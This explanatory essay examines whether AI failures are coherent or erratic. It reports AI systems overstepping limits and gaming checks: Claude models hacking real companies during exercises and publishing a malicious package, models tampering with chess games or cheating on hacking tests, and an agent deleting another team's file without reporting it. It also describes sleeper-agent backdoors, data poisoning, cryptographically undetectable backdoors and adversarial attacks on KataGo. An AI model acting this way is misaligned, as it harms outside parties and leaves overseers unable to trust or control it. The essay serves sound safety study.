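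In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's work on those tasks, but the model still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would always have a model that underperformed on the next year's. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their models are artificial because they installed the characters themselves, so the experiment can't show how often a model would develop such a split on its own.

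The old result has therefore held up in robots that start with broad pre-training and in small language models, mostly where researchers deliberately made the training ambiguous. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, whose training is far more varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralisation, which suggests that nobody has yet found an equally clear example in those models.

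### Useless goals and harmful ones

The CoinRun agent's failure is very selective, because the agent could still run, jump and dodge but used those skills to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this directly in other games by scoring failing agents on the goal they seem to be pursuing, and finds that they keep enough skill to pursue it. The models that always choose A are a weaker example. They may still be able to do arithmetic, but choosing A doesn't require it. A dangerous system would have to use its skill to pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent does.

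Most of the mistaken goals in these experiments are useless rather than harmful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where keys open chests and only chests bring a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Such goals look harmless partly because a goal learned in training has to match the intended one in that setting, so it is usually something closely related, such as a place, a colour or a step towards the intended goal.

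A closely related flaw can still lead to terrible choices. Mishra and colleagues asked their models whether to earn money by killing people or through honest work. When killing was option A, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on biased questions chose it in 84 per cent of 50 attempts, compared with 4 per cent before that training. It never chose killing when that was option B. Like the car with a missing term, the model gave no weight to the harm, rather than coming to favour it. This was a single question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

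None of these systems could do much damage, whatever goal it pursued. The catastrophic cases that Shah and colleagues describe are hypothetical and involve far more capable systems. Such a system could have many more ways to advance a mistaken goal, but it might also understand its instructions well enough not to acquire one. The coin and soup-tin experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

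## Do failing models act coherently or erratically?

Kruel expected unintended behaviour to be chaotic and therefore incompetent. The CoinRun agent is a small counterexample, since it pursued the same wrong goal in level after level. But when stronger models fail at harder tasks, their mistakes are often much less consistent.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into two parts. *Bias* is how far a system's average result lies from the intended one, and *variance* is how widely its results scatter around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the intended result, then

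error = bias² + variance.

Suppose three cars each approach a stop line four times. The table shows how many metres past the line each car stopped on each approach; negative numbers mean it stopped short.

| Car | Four stops | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Erratic | −3, 3, −3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
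| Mixed | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The late car and the erratic car have the same error, but only the late car behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong spot.

A wrong objective should produce bias, because a system that favours the wrong result will tend to bring it about whenever it can. The casualty-seeking car hits people on every trip. But bias doesn't prove the objective is wrong. A stalled car also makes the same error every time, and so does a car that always misreads a police officer's hand signals. To tell these cases apart, we have to check whether the system does anything skilful to produce its error.

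### The Hot Mess study

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the usual fears about AI assume a superintelligence would be "supercoherent", meaning it would single-mindedly pursue one goal. He wrote that people are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they are a "hot mess" of irrational and self-undermining behaviour. He asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, animals, humans and organisations by either intelligence or coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

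Those were opinions, but *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein also worked on, measured the errors of actual models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question, then calculated *error-incoherence*, which is variance divided by total error. For software repairs, they scored each attempt by which of the project's tests the new code passed. For multiple choice, they used a version of the calculation that works on probabilities.

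Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer and on repairs that took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one question about disconnection almost every time. This doesn't quite prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a long argument can probably reach more of the wrong options than a short one, whichever model produces it.

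The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The casualty-seeking car has nearly the opposite flaw, since it reliably pursues the wrong target.

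Other work also suggests that capable models can still act erratically. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency between identical runs as independent of capability. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that calculated an average profit correctly in its first few turns, then kept rereading the file and repeating the calculation until it ran out of turns.

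Averaging several answers makes a model steadier. With o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the mixed car could average four stops, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error from 8 to 5. But averaging isn't possible for a real car, or for an agent whose actions are irreversible.

In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues present their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

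### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post about the study, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. The measure describes the makeup of a model's errors, not how many there are. A superhuman system with a few scattered errors would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the small networks in the surface experiment were biased because they lacked ability, which reveals little about capable systems with the wrong aim. Finally, it argues that error-incoherence mostly stayed the same or fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions.

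One of the researchers accepted some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised summary describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and the finding about long tasks as the most robust.

For selective failure, the measure has a more specific problem, which is that consistency between runs differs from competence within a run. Suppose an agent should never do a certain harmful thing, but does it on a share p of its runs. If the act counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the error is p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

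p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

An agent that robbed a bank on one run in a hundred would score 0.99, which means almost perfectly incoherent, even if it carried out every robbery flawlessly. Training that made the robberies rarer would raise the score further. So a high score is compatible with the kind of competent misconduct that Kruel thought unlikely.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They divide bias into two parts, how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. When developers train a model on a poor objective, they worry that the second part would come to dominate as the model improves, because variance and the first part should both shrink. The study therefore has little bearing on a car with a missing term in its cost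 function, or on any other system trained to do the wrong thing.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during exercises. The models' task was to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's machine. The testers had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

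In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package in a public library, expecting its target to install it. The model kept trying for most of the session and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a login that the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called all this a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence after only 1 per cent of its actions.

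Anthropic then reran the model from just before it committed to the plan. Adding evidence that the system was real increased how often the model wrote that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. An explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when three turns had passed.

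These reruns suggest that the model could recognise a real system and could stop, but that its momentum on the task usually overrode both abilities. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. In July it had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

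The misconduct was also fairly repeatable. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. By the formula above, those rates give error-incoherence scores of 0.2 and 0.7. The newer models are safer in this test, although their failures would count as far more erratic.

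One incident ended partly by luck. An internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, about 90 per cent of such runs would end within 400 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Erratic behaviour would make the model safer here, because an erratic agent will eventually abandon a bad plan by accident.

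Developers had deliberately trained the models to hack well and to persist with difficult tasks, and the exercises told them to hack something. The developers didn't intend them to hack outsiders, but the same skills worked just as well on those targets. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned exercise or tried to escape oversight. Like the car with the missing term, they gave too little weight to outsiders but didn't set out to hurt them. Such cases also seem rare. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, although the models presumably had no similar opportunity in most of those runs.

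### How often agents cheat

Smaller offences are much more common, and some are very consistent. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which models had to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 per cent.

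The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked five models for cheating in its hacking exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated at least once. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

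Telling agents not to cheat helps, but doesn't stop all of them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with and without warnings. A list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more with a warning than without one. The remaining cheating relied less on searching the web for answers and more on probing the test's infrastructure. Agents may have been looking for any way to cheat that was still open, or the warnings may have worked better against web searches.

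The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary work. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

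GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so skilled agents evidently don't have to cheat often. The tenfold gap between it and Gemini 4 Neon is probably due more to training than to general ability.

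These averages only partly show whether the cheating is systematic. Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0 per cent, might always cheat in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, which would be pure bias. It might instead cheat 8 per cent of the time in every scenario, which would give an error-incoherence of 0.92. The range is narrower for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because bias must account for at least 63 per cent of its error no matter how its cheating is spread across the scenarios.

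### The genie coefficient

Raghavan and Schneier, like Kruel, note in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing. They add that AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to act in ways nobody wants, and mention two cases in which a crash would have done less harm. One agent hit a snag in a routine task and ended up deleting a company's database and all its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

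Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* proposes a measure of how far an agent's actions depart from what its user reasonably meant. An agent can act like a genie in two ways. It can take a request too literally, for example by buying a coffee plantation when someone asks for coffee. Or it can do what the user wanted but cause harm in the process, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. Plain mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when asked for the third's, don't count.

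The coefficient has no formula yet, but Schneier and Raghavan describe how a test might work. Each task would contain a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers would judge agents by their worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also measure whether the agent finished its work, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing every task. They would test the same model with different tools and degrees of freedom, since both affect how much trouble it can cause.

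Such a test would detect rare but competent misconduct that error-incoherence counts as noise. It might also help separate two explanations that Raghavan and Schneier tend to conflate. They write that AI doesn't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. That may explain the coffee plantation case, but it doesn't fit Mythos 5 well, because copies of the same model readily recognised real systems when they had no task to finish.

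Evidence from everyday use consists mostly of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping types, labelling 43.4 per cent as overeagerness and 17.2 per cent as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to write about an agent that deleted their files than one that dithered, so the reports can't show whether coherent or erratic failures are more common.

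### Hard problems and tempting shortcuts

The kind of failure seems to depend on the task. 2025 models tended to fail erratically on long, difficult problems with a clear right answer, such as science questions and software repairs. When a forbidden shortcut leads to the result a task rewards, agents more often fail competently and in the same direction, though the best-behaved ones now rarely do so in Gray Swan's scenarios. None of these studies found a model working steadily towards a large goal of its own.

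Kruel could reply that taking over the world would be an extremely long and difficult task, and so one on which errors should scatter. Hägele and colleagues likewise expect variance to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. This is a good argument against any plan in which every step must work the first time. It is weaker when an agent can try again. A step that fails nine times in ten will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts with probability

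1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Mythos 5 took roughly 1,300 actions between deciding to publish the package and publishing it, and most of what it tried failed. But repeated attempts give people more chances to notice, and the library removed the package within an hour.

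## Failures confined to rare situations

If an agent fails only in one rare kind of situation, and always fails there, an outsider who can create that situation can make the agent fail at will. If someone identifies the situation, the owner can prevent every failure by keeping the agent out of it.

### Why training neglects rare cases

Suppose that one situation makes up a fraction q of a system's training. The system succeeds at a rate b in that situation and at a rate a everywhere else, so its overall success rate is

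(1 − q)a + qb.

Suppose rare situations make up 1 in 100,000 cases, and a system's success rate is 0.99 in common situations and 0 in rare ones. Its overall success rate is 0.98999. Raising the rate in rare situations from 0 to 0.99 would add about 0.00001 to the overall rate, and training could gain the same amount by raising the rate in common situations from 0.99 to 0.99001. Common situations also supply nearly all the training examples, so training mostly improves performance in those.

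A system fails in a rare situation when a rule that works nearly everywhere else gives the wrong answer there, and training contains too few examples to correct it. Rarity alone doesn't cause failure, because what a system learns from common situations often carries over to rare ones, which is how most drivers cope the first time they meet a loose horse on the road.

The overall rate also depends on who chooses the situations. If an opponent can create the situation that triggers the failure 97 times out of 100, the same system succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time.

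### A superhuman Go program that loses to a beginner

Something very similar happened in Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in "visits" to possible positions. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

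Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the program first played early versions of KataGo from partway through training, then later versions, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

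The first attacker trained this way won by getting KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker found a much more fundamental weakness.

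The attacker gets KataGo to build a closed loop of stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before the tenth move. At move 20, the attacker started a small group that looked dead by normal standards, and from move 74 it used that group to slowly surround a loop of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move that someone with a few months' practice might find, but it never played that move. In most such games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

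The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. One likely reason is that the search relies on the network's estimates. If the network rates an endangered group as safe, the search tends to neglect the moves that would save it.

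The attacker is bad at Go. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A member of the research team who was new to the game beat it. Another member, an expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's game records. Playing without a computer's help, the expert then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used loops to beat several other leading programs.

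Beating KataGo by ordinary strength is much harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin started with a two-stone advantage. He also had five hours of thinking time plus overtime in each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

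KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a later post about this research, blamed the blind spot on how seldom loops occur. Fights between large groups vary enormously, and self-play explores the usual kinds fairly well. But it rarely produces loops, and what the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well to loops. The developer therefore expects KataGo to have many separate flaws in positions with loops, and expects any one attacker to find only one or two before it stops searching.

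### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions that lead to loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a repaired version of KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different loop.

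In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo with this repair and tried two other defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that attacker. For the second, they trained a Go program that used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of the convolutional network KataGo used at the time. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table compares the results with Wang and colleagues' original result.

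| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loop | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games once the defended program had 4,096 visits, and the nine-round version nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds. Learning to resist a known attack also took fairly little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Finding all the flaws is harder, because a program that has learned to defend one loop may still lose to another that looks much the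 same to a person.

In the "gift" attack, which uses no loop, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot capture one in return because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. That rule changes the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions, and the same shape of stones is harmless in most games where it appears. KataGo's developer suspects that the network has learned to ignore the rule, which would be a sensible simplification in almost all positions.

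In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to change the agent's goal substantially. KataGo's practice positions have worked less well. They make up a smaller share of its games, but the variety of situations they need to cover may matter more. Only the coin's location had to vary in CoinRun, whereas loops vary in size, in what lies inside them, in how they connect to other groups and in much else, so a few hundred thousand examples can still omit most combinations.

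A different network may yet solve the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types and report that the result handles loops better and plays more strongly. Tseng and colleagues describe a similar hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo's main training run began moving to transformers in August 2026. The project describes these networks as stronger than all its earlier ones, but its updates give no results against loops. The same month, Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can still beat the best programs by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He described the method but did not report a test of it against the new networks.

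KataGo plays to win in all of these games, so its objective is intact. But it lacks the skill to handle certain positions that rarely arise unless an opponent aims for them.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Self-driving cars drive so far that they meet rare situations even though nobody is aiming for them. On average, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, seem to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports a company statement that they have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo's researchers found a similar reduction, 92 per cent, in a comparison published in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Both figures come from the company, but the gap is large.

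The same cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

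Waymo explained the cause two months later in a recall notice, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to let the bus through. Each part seems reasonable on its own, and most road users would welcome a car that makes way for buses.

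All 3,067 cars in the recall had the fault, but Waymo knew of only 12 police citations for it over about seven weeks, or one for every 256 cars, and no collisions. There must have been more violations, since drivers who pass a school bus often aren't cited, but failures this rare would barely affect the fleet's crash statistics.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for a school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

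In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The query covered the right issue, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The car had been the first to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

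In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the recall had fixed the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun a new inquiry to find out. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The agency hasn't concluded that the repair failed, and the later incidents may have other causes, as the one in January did. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

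Waymo has handled two other rare situations by avoiding them. Its software could let a car drive into standing water on a fast road, or enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. While Waymo worked on permanent repairs, it added weather restrictions to address the flooding problem and limited freeway driving to address the construction zone problem, according to recall letters from NHTSA. KataGo can't reliably avoid rare positions this way, because its opponent chooses half the moves.

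### How these cars differ from one that seeks casualties

A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 was much worse than the incidents at the bus stops. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, as it normally did after a minor crash. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond to a crash.

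Like the Waymo car at the bus stops, the Cruise car carried out a manoeuvre that is normally considerate but was dangerous in that situation. The Cruise car would have stayed where it was if it had detected the person underneath, and the Waymo car would have kept waiting if it had correctly predicted what the bus would do. The casualty-seeking car would use the same information to do more harm.

A Waymo car's other abilities also still protect people while it makes this mistake. According to Waymo's recall notice, the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians worked normally as the cars passed the buses. A child who stepped out would be in danger because the car needs room to stop, but it would brake. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo claims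 that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour and that its own car was going significantly slower (Education Week, 2026). If that is right, the car's other abilities limited the harm.

The school-bus fault was also partly a flaw in the car's objective, since Waymo's remedy changed which of two aims comes first. The bad ranking had done no visible damage until a change in the prediction software brought the two aims into conflict. A system may well contain other bad rankings that no situation has yet exposed.

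### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

People can also deliberately train a system to behave differently in a rare situation. Computer scientists call this a *backdoor*. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with a hidden security hole. Ordinary safety training afterwards often failed to remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke the harmful behaviour, some learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

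This differs from KataGo's blind spot because the model remains competent when the trigger appears but pursues the wrong goal. Inserting a security hole that a reviewer might miss takes about as much skill as writing sound code.

An attacker may not need much influence over training to plant a simple trigger. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough for both a 600-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result may not extend to skilled misconduct. The 2026 experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues came closer to skilled misconduct, because their models kept their knowledge but withheld it on tasks with the wrong label or from a later year.

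### A proof that some planted flaws escape every practical test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can hide a flaw that no efficient test will find. Their first method uses *digital signatures*, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message.

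Suppose a bank buys a program f that decides on loan applications. The seller secretly replaces it with a program f′ that treats some of the small digits in each application as a message and others as a signature:

f′(x) = "approve" if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise.

Anyone who has the secret key can get a loan by slightly altering an application. f and f′ disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find one. As long as forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding the flaw by trying inputs, no matter how cleverly the tester chooses them.

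Random testing would be hopeless. If one application in 2¹²⁸ contained a valid signature (an invented figure), a tester who tried a billion applications a second for the age of the universe would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of finding one.

This result requires that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. It also requires that the tester have limited computing time and see only the program's answers. An expert who could read the program might well spot the code that checks signatures.

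Hiding a flaw from someone who can inspect the whole model is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to do it only for certain simple kinds of model. One kind takes many random measurements of each input, then learns how much weight to give each measurement. The dishonest developer chooses measurements that look random but share a secret pattern, and otherwise trains the model exactly as prescribed, on the prescribed data. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer with a small adjustment to the input. Even with access to all the weights and training data, an inspector could not tell these measurements from truly random ones without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

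Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable. No method can promise to catch all backdoors, but one could still catch many, so their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is a little too broad. They also did not show how to hide a flaw in a large language model from full inspection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors are not cryptographic when an attacker plants them by corrupting training data, which is more limited access than control over the finished model.

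A defender can also sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. The defender runs the model on randomised variations of the input instead of the input itself, then works out the right answer from the outputs. The randomising will probably remove any trigger in the original input. Few people would expect good conduct to follow such a simple pattern, so there is no obvious way to apply the method to conduct.

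### Could a hidden trigger arise by accident?

The proof depends on somebody choosing a secret and hiding it, which does not happen in ordinary training. Ordinary training is about as likely to produce a working signature check by chance as a secure cipher, so we have no reason to think that accidental flaws are undetectable in the same sense. KataGo's flaw involving loops was hard to find, but Wang and colleagues found it with 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and people could then learn to exploit it by studying the games.

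Accidental flaws can still go unnoticed for a long time. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before them. If a program can have such a flaw after years of expert use in a game with simple rules, a system that acts in the wider world could easily have several.

The experiments with planted triggers are weaker evidence that such failures could arise by accident. They show that a network can learn a skilled, harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and that later training may not remove it. But the researchers deliberately trained the behaviour using examples of what to do when the trigger appeared. Ordinary training would have to produce both the behaviour and its restriction to rare cases without such examples.

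There is also some reason to expect accidental failures in rare situations to be incompetent, because training gives a system as little feedback there on its skills as on its goals. KataGo, for example, misjudged groups in exactly the positions that self-play had neglected. This supports Kruel's view that unintended behaviour is seldom effective.

An AI can still fail effectively in an unfamiliar situation, because the situation can be new in a way that matters to its goal but not to its skills. Moving the coin didn't change the jumps or obstacles the CoinRun agent faced, so it ran as well as ever, but towards the wrong place. An accidental trigger for skilled misconduct would probably also be a broad change in circumstances rather than a secret password. Claude Mythos 5 kept treating its targets as simulated after its exercise had reached real companies, and it needed no new skills to break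 into them.

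## Does a narrow flaw stay narrow in a language model?

KataGo's trouble with loops didn't make it worse at ordinary Go, and the school-bus fault barely affected the rest of a Waymo car's driving. Bad behavior spreads more easily in language models. Since early 2025, researchers have repeatedly taught a model one bad habit, such as writing unsafe code, and found that it then behaved badly in unrelated conversations.

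### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Companies often adapt a finished model to a particular job by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that contained a security hole the assistant didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new requests.

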